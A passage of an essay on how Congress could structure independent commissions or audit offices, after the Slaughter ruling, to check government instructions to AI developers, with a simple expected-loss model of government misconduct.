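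Congress could also require a minimum number of members, or more than a bare majority of votes, before a commission can act, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. Suppose a commission has five members, at most three from one party, and needs four votes. If the president dismisses the two opposition members, the remaining three cannot act. This deadlock protects the public if the commission must approve the government's instructions to AI developers before they take effect, because no new instructions can be approved. But if the commission's job is to investigate the government, the deadlock shields the government from investigation.

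*Slaughter* also leaves room for independent bodies that exercise no executive power. The Supreme Court distinguished the power to sue or issue binding rules from powers to investigate and inform, which may merely assist Congress. The Government Accountability Office, for example, audits federal agencies for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. A similar office could test the AI systems that agencies buy and publish the results, without deciding what any system should say. The ruling also doesn't cover state auditing laws, because it concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution, although Congress could still override those laws.

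The accountability objection is weaker against an office that only publishes, because voters still decide whether to punish the government. In the earlier example, the chances of detection and punishment were each 0.2, so the government's expected loss was 4, less than its gain of 10. If regular testing raised the chance of detection to 0.9, the expected loss would be 18, and the government would hold back. But if the chance of punishment were only 0.1, the expected loss would be 9 even with regular testing, and the government would still go ahead.
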